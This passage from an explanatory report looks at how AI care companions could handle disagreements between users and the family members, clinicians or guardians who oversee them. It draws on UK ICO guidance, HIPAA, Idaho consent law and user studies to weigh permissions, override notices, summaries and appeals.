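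Under UK data protection law, the right to request the transcript belongs to the girl, according to the regulator's guidance, *What data protection rights do children have* (ICO). Her father can use it only if she authorises him, she doesn't understand the right well enough, or his doing so is clearly in her best interests. In Scotland, companies should usually assume that a child of 12 understands the right. In borderline cases anywhere in the UK, a company should consider the child's maturity, any duty of confidentiality, and the possible harm from releasing or withholding the information.

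Unless the law requires disclosure, the company should refuse the transcript, tell the girl about the request and suggest that her father speak to the therapist. The therapist could explain to the father in general terms how he can help, and offer a meeting where the girl tells him about the drinking herself. If the drinking became dangerous, the therapist might have to tell him without the girl's agreement, and should normally warn her first.

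### Designs for handling disagreement

Separate permissions would let different people control different decisions. The man with early dementia could control his reminders and conversations, share decisions about medicines with his doctor, and let his daughter approve large payments. The family would need time to set this up and would have to review it as his abilities change. Too many permissions could also recreate the burden that Meng's participants described. CareMirror's permission-based sharing is the closest tested example, but it has been tested only as a prototype.

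In the United States, a clinic also has to respect parents' legal rights when it chooses a companion's settings. HIPAA Journal reports a complaint against Fairview Health Services, a health system that limited parents' access to the online records of children over 12. Federal officials told Fairview that HIPAA permits parents to see their children's records. A clinic that gave every 13-year-old sole control of a companion's transcripts could face a similar complaint.

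When the person can't decide, a companion could follow a stated order of authority. Idaho has one for medical consent. *Persons Who may Give Consent to Care for Others* lists a court-appointed guardian first, then someone the patient named in a power of attorney, then the patient's spouse, then other relatives. A companion could store the names and the decisions each person may make, but someone would have to check these details against the legal documents and update them after a divorce or a new court order. The list also doesn't help when people with equal authority disagree, such as two daughters or separated parents. Health services have experience with such lists, but there is little evidence on how well they would work in a companion.

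The companion should also tell the person when someone overrides their choice, and say who did it and why. The ICO's *Parental controls* similarly asks online services to show children an obvious sign, such as a lit icon, while a parent is monitoring them. Telling the person may start an argument, and someone with dementia may find the same bad news upsetting each time they hear it. A notice can also fail if its wording is unclear. One woman in Meng's study stopped when a warning told her to contact her family, although she didn't fully understand why. Her experience comes from everyday use, but the study didn't compare different kinds of notice.

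Summaries can give a parent or clinician useful information without exposing a whole conversation. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), most parents wanted the option to read full transcripts, especially for younger children, while parents of older children more often favoured alerts about worrying messages. A summary for the 15-year-old's father could say that she has been stressed and would like help talking to him. But the AI may leave out the drinking, or she may remove it herself if she can edit the summary. Researchers have mostly tested whether people like the idea of summaries, and therapists have tried them for homework, but it is still unknown whether they help families resolve disagreements.

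Finally, people need somewhere to appeal. Illinois lets a parent who can't get a therapy record go to court, and anyone entitled to see the record can add a statement disputing what it contains. A court is too slow and expensive for an argument about quiet hours or a walk to the shop. A clinic could have an independent advocate or a clinician from outside the case hear minor disputes within a few days, though this would take staff time. The clinic would also need a rule that, until a dispute is decided, the companion keeps to the option that is easier to reverse unless someone is in danger. Under that rule, the company would withhold the girl's transcript from her father for the time being, because it could still release the transcript later but couldn't undo his having read it.
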